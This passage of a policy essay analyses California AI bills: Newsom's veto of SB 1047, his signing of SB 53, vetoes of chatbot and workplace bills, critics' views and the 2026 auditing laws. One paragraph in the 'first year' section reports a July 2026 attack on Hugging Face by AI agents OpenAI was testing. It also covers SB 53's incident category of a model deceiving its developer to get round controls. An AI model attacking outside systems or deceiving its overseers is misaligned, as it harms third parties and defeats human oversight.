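The legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. This is nearly the same premise as Newsom's, but the legislature still chose to start with the largest models, as Michael Cohen had suggested after the veto.

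Newsom may have changed his mind because SB 53 requires much less of developers, which could have eased his fear for innovation. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". But the lighter requirements don't address his worry that SB 1047 would falsely reassure the public because it left out some models. If anything, SB 53 carries more risk of false reassurance, since it covers the same kinds of models but requires less of their developers.

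The experts' report is a better explanation of why Newsom accepted compute as a first filter, but only a partial one. It gave him a respectable reason to do so, and he called it "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". But the report advised against using compute alone. SB 53 follows that advice only in form, because the test it adds is the developer's revenue, which doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Like SB 1047's cost floor, the revenue test is meant to protect startups.

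The politics had changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta supported it. But GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the largest names in the industry spent millions on a late campaign against the bill. The Trump administration had also revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and Newsom justified the new law partly by the lack of national safety standards. Those standards were also lacking in 2024, when he used the same point to defend California's right to act.

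Newsom may have sincerely thought in 2024 that model size was a poor basis for regulation, but his signature on SB 53 shows that he did not think this was enough reason to reject a bill. SB 1047's heavy duties are a more plausible reason for the veto, though he mentioned them only briefly in his letter, when he complained about "stringent standards".

### The bills about how people use AI

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. The bill dealt with companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend. According to PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025), it would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating.

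AB 1064 met the test in Newsom's 2024 letter about as well as any bill could. It concerned a particular product, a vulnerable group of users and harms that had already happened, and did not depend on the size of the model. The R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* quotes his veto message, which said the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He has a point about the wording. Nearly any chatbot that can hold an open conversation is foreseeably capable of saying something harmful, so a cautious company might have refused to serve anyone under 18. Ball had made the same kind of argument about how "high-stakes" rules expand.

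PYMNTS instead attributed the veto to Newsom's fear that technology companies would leave the state. The companies had warned of this, but the sentence PYMNTS quoted from his message was about preparing young people for a future full of AI. As with SB 1047, industry pressure and a reasonable objection both favored a veto, so his motive is hard to determine.

Newsom did accept some rules for chatbots. On 13 October the California Governor's Office (2025) listed SB 243, a narrower law on companion chatbots, among the bills he had signed. But he also vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employment decisions are an obvious example of the critical decisions he had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring, and notifying workers is a fairly light requirement.

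Newsom has signed and vetoed both bills about uses of AI and bills about models, so whether a bill covers uses or models predicts his decision poorly. The burden on companies predicts it better, although his veto of SB 7 shows that he could find even a notice requirement too burdensome.

### How the critics judged SB 53

Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House for part of 2025, viewed SB 53 much more favorably than SB 1047. TechCrunch reported that in an August 2025 post in Hyperdimensional, he credited the bill's drafters with respecting technical reality and showing some legislative restraint, and thought it had a good chance of becoming law.

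This is consistent with his views in 2024. SB 53 leaves out two things he had objected to, liability for other people's misuse and an open-ended regulator, and it adopts part of the transparency plan he proposed with Daniel Kokotajlo. Under that plan, the public would have learned of major new capabilities while models were still in development. But SB 53 requires only that the state receive confidential summaries about models in internal use.

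Ball and Alan Rozenshtein considered their most fundamental objection to SB 1047 to be that one state should not set AI safety policy for the country. That objection also applies to SB 53. Newsom hoped the law would be "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", which is what they had feared. However, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, and Newsom asked the legislature to align the law with any national standards that were at least as protective.

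Other free-market critics disliked SB 53. The R Street Institute called it "scaled-back but still problematic" and claimed that it lets state agencies "unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe". The law gives them no such power. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public or ignores its own framework. Neither can approve or block a model. Opponents had misdescribed SB 1047 in similar ways. On the other side, the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the centre's affiliated action fund had co-sponsored.

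### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of how well it works. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and model reports but not the incident reports, which the law exempts from public records requests.

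The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how narrowly SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which the attack involved. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that description. SB 1047's reporting rule would have been more likely to apply, because it also covered models acting on their own in ways no user had asked for.

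The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident and revising it regularly. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about which models and developers the law covers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of an incident. The legislature would have to widen that definition on its own initiative.

### The auditing bills of 2026

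On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Both concern the outside checks that SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 left out. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, says that SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency in which "independent verification organizations" will assess AI systems. The law sets requirements for these organizations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It takes effect in January 2027. McNerney presented it as putting into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel.

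SB 813 changed before it reached Newsom. The June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed for a hearing on 1 July, would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a more demanding one for safety. Failure to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it. By the time Newsom signed the bill, its title no longer mentioned the commission, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as "Independent verification organizations".

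According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law.

SB 813 comes closer than SB 53 to what Newsom had asked for in 2024. In the June version, assessors would have examined AI systems of any size in operation, considering their intended purpose, the people they affected, and the likelihood and severity of potential harm. That would have met his objections about both size and use. But the framework is voluntary, so any developer can ignore it, whatever the size of its model or the danger it poses, whereas SB 1047's audits would have been compulsory.

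When he signed the two bills, Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). By then Anthropic, a leading AI company, wanted stricter rules than either bill contained. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was time to go beyond transparency. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a compute threshold for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government be able to block the release of models that fail.
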